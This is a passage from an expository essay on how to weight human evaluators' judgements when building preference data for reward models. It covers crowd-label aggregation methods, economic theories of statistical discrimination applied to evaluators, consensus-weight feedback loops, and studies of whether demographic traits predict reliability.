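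Results improved in 32 of 36 comparisons and fell slightly in the other four. With direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, but ten of those involved SimPO, which was unstable on some of the data. In the worst case, SimPO training cut Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard from 36.9% to 6.1%. With the new method the rate after training was 26.1%, still below where it started.

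Most of the benefit seems to come from the estimated labels. Llama's Arena-Hard score stayed above the baseline without the loss scaling (45.4%) but fell below it without the label estimation (42.5%). However, the label estimation also raised the share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties from 12% to 29%, so some of the gain may come from dropping doubtful comparisons rather than from identifying reliable evaluators. Simply removing judgements that evaluators had marked as uncertain raised the score to 45.2%, about half of the full gain on Arena-Hard. A better test would have kept equal votes and dropped the same number of contested comparisons.

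Most MultiPref evaluators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but a few fell below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that the low scorers were mainly people who had judged very few comparisons, so a low score often reflected too little data.

### Four assumptions

The log-odds rule and the Dawid-Skene model both need each question to have one true answer. Huang and colleagues say that their "true preference" is a statistical summary and is not meant to force a single correct answer, but the calculation still counts every departure from it as an error. People with a consistent minority view are therefore rated inaccurate, just as they get a low scale parameter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests weighting the loss by self-consistency instead. This would avoid penalizing these people, but it would also give full weight to someone who is consistently wrong about a fact.

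Evaluators must also make their errors independently. Suppose that in the earlier trio the two weaker evaluators learned from the same outdated handbook and always give the same answer. They are still right 60% of the time, but they now win every vote. The Dawid-Skene model would estimate their accuracy at 100% and the first evaluator's at 58%. Its labels would be right 60% of the time, even though the first evaluator alone is right 90% of the time.

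Milder dependence also does damage. Grofman and colleagues consider a group whose members are each 60% accurate but have a 20% chance of copying one opinion leader. However large the group, its majority is right only about 60% of the time, whereas an independent group would approach 100%. For numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth:

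J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. At that correlation, no number of judges is worth more than five independent ones.

If a developer gives extra weight to a whole group, such as everyone with a law degree, and its members share a mistake from their training, the developer counts that mistake many times, with extra weight each time. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting people into blocs whose errors are related, having each bloc settle on one answer, and then weighting the bloc as one voter. The blocs are hard to identify, though, since two people may agree because they share an error or because they are both right.

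The third assumption is that an evaluator's accuracy is stable across questions. Someone who is right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones averages 75% if the two kinds are equally common, which gives a weight of 1.10. The correct weights are 2.94 on the easy questions and 0.20 on the hard ones. The same problem arises if a pharmacist judges both doses and contracts. Hard questions can also make evaluators' errors less independent, because people tend to miss the same things. Passonneau and Carpenter report that evaluators marking names in text often overlooked the same difficult ones.

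Finally, when there is no answer key, the method works only if most evaluators do better than chance. The votes on the 100 questions in the earlier example fit accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, but they fit 10%, 40% and 40% equally well if every inferred answer is reversed, so the developer has to assume that most evaluators are usually right. If most of them think Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president, and make similar mistakes elsewhere, the method will give lower weights to the people who are better informed.

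Gold questions can identify the correct solution. The *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two AI classifiers with the Dawid-Skene method. It used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values and assumed that the classifiers were more often right than wrong. Two labellers would otherwise provide very little information, since their votes show only how often they agree.

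### The case for equal weights

When the estimates are poor, equal weights may do better. Zheng, Li and colleagues compared 17 ways of combining answers on five sets of real crowd work in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017). The Dawid-Skene method beat a simple majority clearly on three of them:

| Task | Simple majority | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 89.7% | 93.7% |
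| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 93.3% | 96.0% |
| How relevant is a document to a topic? | 54.2% | 61.3% |
| How adult is a website's content? | 36.04% | 36.05% |

On the relevance task, two other weighting methods scored 48.2% and 45.3%, while majority vote scored 54.2%. On the fifth task, which asked people to rate the emotion in a text on a numerical scale, the plain average had a smaller error than every method that tried to weight people by quality. Zheng and colleagues think those methods probably misjudged the workers. More elaborate models were not reliably better either. One that added a difficulty level for each question never beat Dawid-Skene by more than half a point and took hundreds of times as long to run.

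Weights also help less when many people answer each question. According to Grofman and colleagues, a simple majority of 13 independent evaluators who are each 80% accurate is right more than 99% of the time. Preference datasets usually have far fewer judgements per comparison, and MultiPref has about four. With so few votes, one badly estimated weight can decide the label, but so can one careless evaluator whose weight the developer failed to lower.

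## Judging a person by the group average

The log-odds formula needs each evaluator's accuracy, which a developer doesn't know for a new hire. The developer may know that people of the same age, or with the same degree, have averaged 80% on gold questions. Using that average as an estimate for the new person is statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by a group's average because information about the individual is incomplete. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, list admissions officers, doctors and police among the people who may do it, although most of the theory is about hiring.

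Economists contrast statistical discrimination with taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker analysed in 1957. In taste-based discrimination, an employer dislikes a group and will give up profit to avoid its members. An employer who discriminates statistically only wants good workers and treats group membership as a clue. The two may behave alike at first, but they respond differently to better information. If a member of a distrusted group gets 490 of 500 gold questions right, a developer who was relying on averages will raise that person's weight, while a developer who dislikes the group may not.

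The statistical theory goes back to two economists who disagreed about where group differences come from. In 1972 Edmund Phelps assumed that groups differ, either in average ability or in how well tests measure them, and worked out how a rational employer would respond. In 1973 Kenneth Arrow showed that employers' expectations can create a difference between groups that start out identical. A developer who uses Phelps's model to work out how far to trust a group average still has reason, given Arrow's result, to ask how that average arose.

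### The Aigner-Cain formula

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, put Phelps's argument in a simple form. Each person has a true ability q, which the employer can't see, and a test score y, which is ability plus a random error u:

y = q + u

The error averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. Scores within a group therefore vary for two reasons: people differ, and the test is noisy. The share of the variance that comes from real differences in ability is

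γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

If one member of a group scores 10 points higher than another, on average only 10γ points of the difference are ability and the rest is luck. The best guess about a person therefore starts at the group mean and moves a fraction γ of the way towards the person's own score:

expected ability = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × test score

The weight γ ranges from 0, when the test is pure noise and everyone's estimate is the group mean, to 1, when the test is perfect and the group mean has no effect. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls noisy scores towards an average. The formula is exact when ability and error follow normal distributions, and otherwise it is the best straight-line estimate.

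Suppose that older evaluators are 80% accurate on average and younger ones 74%, and true accuracy within each group has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. (These figures are invented, and real differences between groups may be smaller or absent.) The variance of true accuracy within each group is then 0.08², or 0.0064. The error variance of a score on n gold questions is about 0.77 × 0.23 / n, where 77% is the midpoint of the two group means. For ten questions that is 0.0177, so γ is about 0.27.

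If an older and a younger evaluator each get 8 out of 10, the older one's estimate is 80%, because the score equals the group mean. The younger one's is 0.73 × 74% + 0.27 × 80%, or 75.6%. Their estimates differ by about 4.4 points because of their age groups, although they did equally well on the same test. Their log-odds weights are 1.39 and 1.13, so the younger evaluator's vote counts for nearly a fifth less. If both later get 80 out of 100, γ, the weight on an evaluator's own score, rises to 0.78 and the gap falls to 1.3 points.

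The table shows how the gap shrinks with testing and how far each kind of estimate typically is from a person's true accuracy. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points, and assume equal numbers of older and younger evaluators.

| Gold questions | γ | Gap between equal scorers | Error: own score only | Error: shrunk to everyone's mean | Error: shrunk to age group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
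| 0 | 0 | 6.0 | no score | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 4.4 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| 28 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

A person's score on ten questions, used alone, is a less accurate guide than the mean for their age group. Shrinkage, which pulls the score towards an average, corrects most of this problem, and the choice of average makes little difference. After ten questions, also using age lowers the typical error only from 7.2 to 6.9 points, so a developer can get most of the improvement without knowing anyone's age.

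### When the group mean should fade

In this example γ equals n / (n + 28), so the group mean counts as much as 28 gold questions. The 28 is the noise in a single question, 0.177, divided by the variance within the group, 0.0064. If members of each group were more alike, with a standard deviation of 4 points, the group mean would count as much as about 111 questions. The mean is therefore most useful for evaluators who have answered few gold questions and for groups whose members are similar. After 500 questions in the original example, the age label should move the estimate by only 0.3 points.

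A weight computed from traits alone never fades like this. The scale parameters that Liu, Lu and Sun fitted to PRISM depend on traits such as age and country, so they stay in the top row of the table no matter how many comparisons the person makes.

Some evidence suggests that employers rely less on first impressions over time. Altonji and Pierret's *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* used an American survey that followed young men and their siblings over several years. The survey recorded their schooling, pay and scores on the AFQT, a military aptitude test whose results employers don't normally see. If firms start by judging people on their schooling and then learn how good they are, pay should come to depend less on schooling and more on whatever the test measures. The data supported this prediction, but did not fit the idea that firms make full use of race as a predictor,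 perhaps because US law forbids it.

An ordinary employer learns how reliable a worker is by watching the work. A developer can't tell from a typical comparison whether the evaluator was right, so it has to learn from gold questions, which have known answers. If a contractor leaves after three weeks and has answered ten of them, the group mean still has 73% of the weight in the developer's estimate of that person's reliability. Contested questions have no answer key, so the developer never collects evidence about how reliable the person is on them that could replace the group mean.

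Using a group mean to estimate individual accuracy treats equally able people unequally, even when the mean is accurate. If an older and a younger evaluator are both truly 80% accurate, then after ten questions the older one's estimate will average 80% and the younger one's 75.6%. Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination, because the estimates are correct on average for each group, but they called the inequality "profoundly disturbing".

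If the developer ignores age and shrinks everybody's estimate towards the common mean of 77%, the estimates after ten questions will be about 2 points too low for older evaluators on average and 2 points too high for younger ones. So with little data, the developer either uses age and rates equally able people differently, or ignores it and misjudges both groups on average. More gold questions reduce both errors. Whether the younger evaluator has grounds for complaint in the meantime is a moral question.

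### When the test is noisier for one group

Unequal treatment can also arise between groups with the same average. Suppose native and non-native English speakers are equally good evaluators, with a mean accuracy of 77% and a standard deviation of 8 points, but the gold questions are full of idioms. Non-native speakers sometimes misread the idioms, which lowers their scores and makes those scores noisier. Aigner and Cain point out that a constant penalty does little harm once the employer knows its size and adds the points back. The extra noise is a bigger problem because no correction can remove it.

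Suppose γ is 0.8 for native speakers and 0.4 for non-native speakers, after the developer has added back the penalty. A native speaker who scores 93% gets an estimate of 89.8%, and a non-native speaker with the same score gets 83.4%. The effect reverses for low scores, so a score of 61% becomes 64.2% for the native speaker and 70.6% for the non-native speaker. The average estimate in both groups is still 77%.

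That balance doesn't help good non-native speakers if the developer selects only the people with the highest estimates. In both groups, about 16% of people are truly more than 85% accurate. If the developer admits everyone whose estimate is above 85% to a better-paid expert tier, 13% of native speakers get in but only 6% of non-native speakers. If the cutoff is 90%, 3.5% of native speakers and 0.5% of non-native speakers get in.

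Aigner and Cain describe an extreme case in which the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other. Everyone in the second group is assigned the group mean, so none of them can pass if the cutoff is higher than that. Competition for scarce places has a similar effect. Fang and Moro report a 1996 proof by Cornell and Welch that as the number of candidates per job increases, the probability that members of the better-measured group get every job approaches one.

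Employers who dislike risk make this worse. In another of Aigner and Cain's models, such employers pay less to workers whose ability is uncertain, so the group with the noisier test earns less on average. Aigner and Cain doubted that this explained much of the real pay gap, because a large firm can spread the risk over many workers. But developers may unintentionally introduce the same discount. Li and Liu's penalty on uncertain estimates, for example, would exclude more members of any group that the gold questions measure badly.

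Phelps mostly assumed that tests were more informative about Black workers than about white ones. Aigner and Cain thought the opposite was more likely and cited findings that the SAT, a college entrance test, predicted Black students' grades less reliably. A developer can check whether the gold questions are equally reliable for each group of evaluators by splitting the questions into two halves and correlating people's scores on the halves, separately for each group. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.8 would take six times as many questions of the same kind, so rewriting the questions in plain English would probably take less work.

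A noisy test can eventually produce a real difference in ability. Fang and Moro describe a 1983 model by Lundberg and Startz in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before looking for a job. Each point of improvement raises their expected pay in proportion to γ, so they invest in proportion to γ too. With the figures above, non-native speakers would train half as much as native speakers. The developer would then find a real gap in average accuracy, caused by its own test.

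### How two identical groups can end up different

In Arrow's model, pay can differ between groups even when the test is the same for both. Suppose a skilled evaluator's work is worth $100 and an employer must spend $20 to check whether a candidate is skilled. If 80% of a group are skilled, the employer spends $25 on checks for each skilled person found and can pay that person $75. If only 40% are skilled, the checks come to $50 and the pay falls to $50. Lower pay gives people less reason to become skilled, which can keep the share at 40%.

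Fang and Moro note a flaw in Arrow's version. An unskilled worker who took the skilled job would earn nothing, so no unskilled workers should apply. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built a tighter model in which pay is fixed and employers decide only whom to promote. They include a simple version that is easy to apply to evaluators.

A place in the expert tier is worth $1,000 to an evaluator. Expert work requires training, which costs each person between nothing and $1,000, with costs spread evenly over that range and in the same way in every group. The developer can't see who has trained, so it relies on a test with three possible results: pass, fail or unclear. Trained people pass 40% of the time, untrained people fail 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. The developer earns $1,000 by promoting a trained person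 and loses $3,000 by promoting an untrained one, so it gains on average from promoting someone with an unclear result only if the chance that they trained is above 75%.

Everything depends on how the developer treats unclear results:

| | Developer promotes them | Developer rejects them |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of promotion, trained | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion, untrained | 20% | 0% |
| Gain from training | $800 | $400 |
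| Share of the group that trains | 80% | 40% |
| Unclear results that belong to trained people | 92% | 67% |
| Developer's best policy | Promote them | Reject them |
| Developer's profit per evaluator | $680 | $160 |

The developer might trust one group and distrust another. Members of the trusted group know that an unclear result will get them promoted, so training guarantees promotion, and 80% of them train. Trained people then account for 92% of the group's unclear results, above the 75% that the developer needs, and the developer concludes that the trust was justified. In the distrusted group, training often goes unrewarded, so only 40% train. Trained people account for just 67% of that group's unclear results, so the distrust looks justified too.

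Both beliefs are accurate, and the developer could defend them with data. Yet the groups have identical talent and training costs. Coate and Loury call the pessimistic belief a negative stereotype and stress that it is a mistake to attribute the gap to the group's inherent limitations. Everyone, including the developer, would be better off with the optimistic outcome.

To test for this loop, the developer could tell the distrusted group that their unclear results will be treated like everybody else's, and then see whether more of them train. Measuring accuracy better won't expose the loop, because the measurements are already right. The test would cost the developer about $120 per evaluator in the first round, before anyone has responded. If 80% then trained, the developer would gain $520 per evaluator in every later round. If the share stayed near 40%, the stereotype would have another cause.

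An employer may not be able to run that experiment alone. In Coate and Loury's model, workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so one generous employer doesn't change their incentives. A developer who hires through a broker is in a similar position. A developer with a long-standing workforce of its own is better placed to run the experiment, and Coate and Loury say that an employer who understood the loop would try different standards. Aigner and Cain suggest another solution to a similar problem: skilled people from the distrusted group could offer to work for lower wages during a trial period.

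Requiring equal promotion rates is a different remedy from requiring equal standards, and it can make the stereotype worse. Suppose the developer must promote 84% of each group, the rate in the trusted group. If the distrusted group makes up less than about 19% of evaluators, the developer loses least by promoting some of its members who failed the test. Members who expect this have less reason to train. In this example, the share of the group who train falls from 40% to 20%, and the developer promotes three-quarters of those who fail.

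Coate and Loury showed that this "patronizing" outcome is possible under fairly general conditions, but that under other conditions equal rates will remove the stereotype. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested both cases in the laboratory. They easily reproduced the good outcome. Where the theory predicts the patronizing outcome, participants invested more than predicted.

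Coate and Loury also ruled out simply requiring equal standards, because a regulator can't see everything an employer relies on. A developer who writes the promotion rule knows what it relies on, so this objection doesn't apply.

The trusted group loses nothing in this model if the other group catches up. Fang and Moro describe later models in which that group does lose, because trained workers become less scarce and training pays less. A trusted group of evaluators could lose in a similar way if the expert tier has a fixed number of places.

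The loop also requires evaluators to know how the developer treats them and to care. If the developer only lowers a group's weight inside the reward model's likelihood, with no effect on pay or promotion, nobody can respond by training less. The next three problems can arise even if evaluators notice nothing.

### Too little data to correct a bad start

A developer who stops using evaluators from a group also stops learning about that group. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Money spent trying other machines can't go into the one that looks best so far, but a gambler who never tries them may keep playing a bad one.

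Suppose a developer's existing evaluators are 77% accurate, and the developer is considering recruiting in a new country where people are actually 80% accurate. The developer gives 20 people there one gold question each and plans to hire in whichever country did better. There is a 37% chance that the 20 people get 15 or fewer right, a score of 75% or less. The developer then hires nobody there, collects no more data, and continues to believe that people in the new country are less accurate than the existing evaluators.

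If a weak group had got 18 out of 20 by luck, the developer would have hired from it, seen more of its work and revised the estimate down. An estimate that is too low doesn't get corrected this way, because the developer doesn't hire from the group and so sees no more of its work. Across many groups and pilots, the mistaken beliefs that survive will therefore tend to be pessimistic. Small groups are especially at risk of being underestimated, since a developer will usually have little data on them to begin with.

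This loop is easier to break than Coate and Loury's because people's accuracy doesn't depend on what the developer believes. The developer only needs to keep testing, for example by reserving a small, randomly chosen share of the work for groups that currently look weak and including gold questions in it. With a hundred people from the new country answering 16 gold questions each, the developer could estimate the group's average accuracy to within about 2.5 points. The random choice matters because a developer who admits only the most impressive candidates from a distrusted group will learn little about the rest.

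### Beliefs that were wrong from the start

The Aigner-Cain formula assumes that the group mean is correct. A developer may have taken it from an old study or a different task, or simply guessed it. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, warn that researchers can mistake this kind of error for dislike or for accurate statistical discrimination. In their review of empirical economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs.

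The three are easy to confuse because the weights look the same in each case. A developer who gives younger evaluators low weights may dislike them, may know that they are less accurate, or may wrongly think so. To tell these cases apart, an observer needs to know the group's actual accuracy and what the developer believes it to be. If the belief is wrong but the weights follow from it, the problem is the belief. The observer can also test for a mistaken belief by showing the developer the correct figure, since someone who was only mistaken should then change the weights.

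Aigner and Cain thought that such mistakes wouldn't last. A rival with correct beliefs would hire the underrated workers and make more money, until the mistaken employers changed their minds or went out of business. This argument is weak for evaluators. Giving the wrong people low weights makes a reward model somewhat worse, but the developer sees only the finished chatbot, which has other faults with many causes. The developer is therefore unlikely to notice the mistake, and a rival is unlikely to notice that it could gain by hiring the underrated evaluators.

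An evaluator's own track record partly corrects for a wrong group average. Suppose the developer believes that younger evaluators average 74% when they actually average 80%. Estimates for them start 6 points too low, but with the shrinkage formula the error falls to 4.4 points after ten gold questions and 1.3 after a hundred, just as the gap did in the first example. The developer could also average the whole group's scores on those questions and see that 74% was wrong. A developer who uses a fixed trait weight and tests nobody will keep the full 6-point error.

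### Scoring evaluators against their own weighted vote

Gold questions cost money, so some systems score people by whether they agree with the group's verdict. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes such a system, which has processed tens of millions of till-receipt items a day for price statistics. Its annotators vote on whether a product name belongs in a category. Each starts with a weight of 1, and the side with more total weight wins. An annotator's weight then rises by 0.1 if they voted with the winning side or falls by 0.1 if they voted against it, staying between 0 and 2.

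The weights thus decide each verdict, which in turn changes the weights. This can be a problem if the developer bases the initial weights on a trait. Suppose three evaluators with degrees start at 1 each, four without start at 0.7 each, and the two groups disagree about a series of questions. The degree holders win the first vote by 3.0 to 2.8. Their weights then rise to 1.1 each and the others' fall to 0.6, so they win the second by 3.3 to 2.4. After seven such questions, the degree holders have a weight of 1.7 each and the others have a weight of 0. Even if one degree holder then changes sides, so that five of the seven evaluators oppose the verdict, the remaining two still win by 3.4 to 1.7.

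If all seven had started with a weight of 1, the four without degrees would have won every vote, and after ten questions the degree holders would have had no weight left. In both cases, the final weights depend only on which side had more total weight at the start, not on which side was right, even though they look like a record of who was reliable.

Beskorovainyi didn't test for this. The study simulated 12 annotators with independent errors: five good, five mediocre and two usually wrong. Its main finding was that the weights barely improved on a simple majority. The results were identical with three votes per item and about two points better with seven, while the Dawid-Skene method beat the majority by six to seven points. The median good annotator and the median mediocre one both finished at the maximum weight of 2, because anyone who agrees with the verdict more than half the time eventually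 reaches the cap. With three votes per item, the verdict was wrong about a fifth of the time, and even the annotators who were usually wrong ended with a median weight of 1.9.

That weakness happens to limit the feedback loop. If the seven evaluators disagree on only 30% of questions, they all gain more weight than they lose. Their weights drift towards 2, and the four without degrees can outvote the other three again. The loop is dangerous mainly when many disputed questions come in a row.

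Beskorovainyi recommends Dawid-Skene or log-odds weights instead, which separate good annotators from bad ones much better when errors are independent. But log-odds weights lack the accidental protection if the developer calculates them from agreement with the verdict. Suppose the three degree holders have been winning the disputed 30% of questions. They agree with the verdict perhaps 99% of the time, which gives each a weight of 4.60, while the four others agree 70% of the time and get 0.85 each. The degree holders then outvote the others by 13.8 to 3.4 for as long as the disagreement lasts.

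The production system has another feedback loop. Once the classifier trained on these labels passes a quality check, it votes as an additional annotator, and its weight rises when its label matches a verdict it helped to decide. Beskorovainyi acknowledges that the model could reinforce its own errors, and suggests capping its weight and sending a fixed share of items only to humans, though neither has been tried.

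A developer can check for the consensus loop without collecting new judgements by replaying the recorded votes with the groups' starting weights swapped. If the other group now ends up with the higher weights, the final weights are not evidence of anyone's reliability. To find out who was right, the developer needs gold questions whose answers come from outside the vote, and these should cover the points on which the groups disagree. Both groups would score very well on easy questions, so their scores would not show who is right about the disputed points.

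## Do demographic traits predict reliability?

The examples of older and younger evaluators in the previous section assumed a six-point gap in accuracy. Researchers have found some real gaps, but most are small and tend to change from one task to the next. Location and language ability seem to matter for some factual work. In preference data, traits such as age, gender and education predict very little about how any one person will judge.

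### Factual tasks

Some early evidence comes from research on search engines, whose developers need people to judge whether a page is relevant to a query. In *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2012), Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling had 263 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform label pages from online books, then compared their labels with an existing set. The job had two versions. The stricter one paid $0.50 for ten pages, admitted only workers with a good record on the platform and included trap questions. The simpler one paid half as much and had fewer checks.

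Location had the strongest link with accuracy. Workers in Asia were less accurate than workers in America and Europe, and Kazai and colleagues suggest that some of them may have lacked the language skills for the task. Age had a correlation of 0.17 with accuracy, so it accounted for roughly 3% of the variance in accuracy between workers (0.17 squared).

Even that 3% may partly reflect which workers took which version of the job. Workers in the stricter version were older (31 on average, compared with 26) and did better work, so pooling the two versions makes age look more useful as a predictor. Within the simpler version, older workers did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

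Women were more accurate than men in the stricter version but less accurate in the simpler one. Most workers in the stricter version lived in America, and most in the simpler one lived in Asia. The American workers were mostly women, and the Indian workers were mostly men. Kazai and colleagues tested one trait at a time, so their results can't separate the effects of gender and location.

Education had no significant link with accuracy, but people who reported a habit closer to the task, reading books more often, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.19).

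Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, controlled for more factors. For their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited 459 people to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each person answered about ten reading-comprehension questions by highlighting words in a passage. Each answer's score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the highlighted words match the answer key. The statistical model estimated the effects of gender, age, race and education together and accounted for differences in question difficulty.

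People with a graduate degree scored 0.060 higher than those with only a high school degree, and women scored 0.031 lower than men. Asian participants scored highest, 0.062 above White participants, 0.092 above Black participants and 0.149 above Hispanic participants. Pei and Jurgens point to known inequalities in education and economic opportunity, but they could not test the causes with their survey. Scores did not rise or fall steadily with age. Compared with the youngest group, people aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher and people aged 60 to 64 scored about the same.

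These estimates are probably less certain than they look, because the model treats ten answers from one person as independent evidence about that person's group. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated judges reduces the 4,576 answers to the equivalent of about 2,400 independent ones. The gap between men and women would then no longer be statistically significant, though the gap for graduate degrees still would be.

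The score is also flawed. People mostly found the right answer but often highlighted too many words around it, which lowered their scores. Pei and Jurgens also checked by hand 50 answers that had received less than a perfect score, and in eight cases the evaluators were right and the answer key was wrong.

A developer could gain more here by combining several people's answers than by choosing evaluators by demographic trait. The model's baseline evaluator, a young Asian man with a high school degree, scored 0.58. Combining the four or five answers to each question gave a score of 0.75. That gain of about 0.17 is larger than any gap between groups.

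POPQUORN also shows how a reference set can make one group look more reliable than another. Pei and Jurgens asked 262 people to rate how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and compared the average ratings from each racial group with scores from an older dataset. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. A developer who treated the older scores as correct would conclude that White evaluators were better at the task, but Pei and Jurgens suspect the gap arose because the older scores came mostly from White people.

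More simply, most of the gap could be due to each comment having more White raters than Black raters. Each comment received about nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the US population, perhaps six came from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating. Agreement between participants was low (alpha = 0.29). At that level, if each person's ratings correlated at 0.4 with the older scores, the average of six people's ratings would correlate at about 0.63.

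### Three analyses of preference data

Three recent analyses have looked for effects of traits in the PRISM feedback data, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Liu and colleagues, who made each person's scale parameter depend on their traits, concluded that rationality varies substantially between demographic groups. They reported coefficients for age, gender and location, and also found that people who were somewhat familiar with language models scored 0.203 above the baseline group, while people who were unsure whether they had used one scored 0.079 below it. Their confidence intervals are very narrow. For being male, for example, the 95% interval is 0.050 to 0.057. However, their table shows only 12 of more than 30 coefficients, and all 12 are statistically significant.

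Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that traits explain little or none of the inconsistency in people's ratings. Their detailed results come from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each person and theme, they divided the variance of the person's ratings on that theme by the variance they would expect from a random selection of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the person rates prompts on that theme similarly, while a ratio near 1 means those ratings vary about as much as a random selection would.

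They then tried to predict this ratio for 97 of the evaluators from 14 characteristics, including race, gender, age, education, income, politics and three psychological measures. None was significant at the 5% level. They found a similar pattern in PRISM, where the occasional significant effect was too small to be useful for screening or weighting people.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to predict the scores out of 100 that the person gave:

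person's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted a person's offset or slope. The offset is higher for people who give generous scores to everything. The slope measures how much a person's score rises when the reward model's score rises by one point. After a correction for running many tests, the only remaining link was between gender and the offset, and gender accounted for 1.8% of the variance.

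| Analysis | Outcome | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | How closely choices follow the pooled reward | About 1,500 | Many significant coefficients, from −0.079 to 0.283 |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | How much harm ratings vary within a theme | 97, in PluriHarms | No significant predictor among 14 |
| Raj | Slope and offset of a person's scores | 1,394 | One significant link, with 1.8% of variance |

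All three results can be correct. They concern different outcomes and treat repeated judgements from the same person differently. A trait can also have a statistically significant effect and still be almost useless for predicting what an individual will do.

### Generosity, slope and noise

Suppose three people score the two answers about South Africa's president. The first gives the Ramaphosa answer 80 and the Zuma answer 40, the second gives them 95 and 55, and the third gives them 65 and 55. The second person has a higher offset than the first, and the third has a flatter slope, but all three prefer the Ramaphosa answer.

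The offset does not affect comparisons, because it raises both answers' scores by the same amount. The one link that held up in Raj's tests therefore concerns how generously men and women score, and it gives a developer no reason to trust either group's comparisons more. In Raj's results, adjusting for each person's slope and offset made predictions of their scores more accurate, but the share of comparisons predicted correctly stayed at 68.3%.

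The slope is closer to Liu and colleagues' scale parameter, but the scale parameter also depends on noise. Suppose someone's scores for the two answers average 80 and 40. If each score varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 30 points, they will put the answers in their usual order only about 83% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5 points, they will almost never reverse the order. So a trait could predict the scale parameter without predicting the slope if people with that trait gave noisier or less noisy scores.

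Ghafouri and colleagues' ratio is meant to detect noise, but it also rises when evaluators make sensible distinctions. For example, an evaluator who notices that one prompt about self-harm is much more dangerous than another will give them very different ratings. The scale parameter also mixes noise with unusual tastes, so a trait that predicts one of these measures does not necessarily predict the others.

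### 42,306 comparisons from 1,500 people

Liu and colleagues got narrow intervals because they treated 42,306 comparisons as independent. Each person supplied about 28 of these comparisons, and many of them share a score. PRISM participants scored each answer, and Liu and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons. Four scored answers to one question yield six comparisons, so one careless score can affect three of them.

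For a claim about men and women in general, the number of people matters more than the number of comparisons. Suppose the scale parameters of people of the same gender vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is less than the 0.283 that the model attributes to being 55 to 64 years old. Even if we knew each person's parameter exactly, a sample of 750 men and 750 women would give the difference between the groups a margin of error of about 0.020, compared with Liu and colleagues' margin of about 0.0035. With the wider margin, the coefficient of 0.053 for men would still be distinguishable from zero, but the coefficient of 0.009 for fluent English would not.

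The coefficients could still matter in combination. If the baseline evaluator has a scale parameter of 1, that person picks the better of two answers 73% of the time when the answers differ by one point. Being male raises this to 74%. For a man aged 55 to 64 who lives in the United States and has never married, the coefficients add up to 0.624, which raises it to 84%. A developer who used these numbers as weights would count this man's vote 62% more heavily than the baseline evaluator's.

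To decide whether to weight evaluators by their demographic traits, a developer would need to know how much people with the same traits differ from one another. Liu and colleagues' model can't be used to estimate this variation, because it gives everyone with the same traits the same scale parameter. If the true parameters of unmarried American men around 60 ranged from 0.2 to 3, their average would be a poor guide to any one of them.

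### What 1.8% of the variance is worth

We can roughly convert 1.8% into points using Raj's estimates. The variance of people's true offsets is 115.7, so their standard deviation is about 10.8 points on the 100-point scale. If a developer knows nothing about an evaluator, the best guess is the average offset, which is within about 21.1 points of the true offset for 95% of people. If the developer knows the evaluator's gender, the standard deviation falls to 10.7 and the 21.1 points fall to about 20.9.

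If there are equal numbers of men and women, 1.8% corresponds to an average difference of about 2.9 points. If the developer picks one man and one woman at random and guesses that the one from the gender that is more generous on average has the higher offset, the guess will be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

This link is nevertheless highly statistically significant. With 1,394 people in two groups, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million samples. With 100 people, the same difference would occur by chance about 18% of the time, and most researchers would report finding no link. Significance depends on the number of people as well as the strength of the link, so a large enough study can make almost any difference significant. Collecting more data does not make a trait a better predictor, however, because its predictive value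 depends on how large the difference is compared with the variation within each group.

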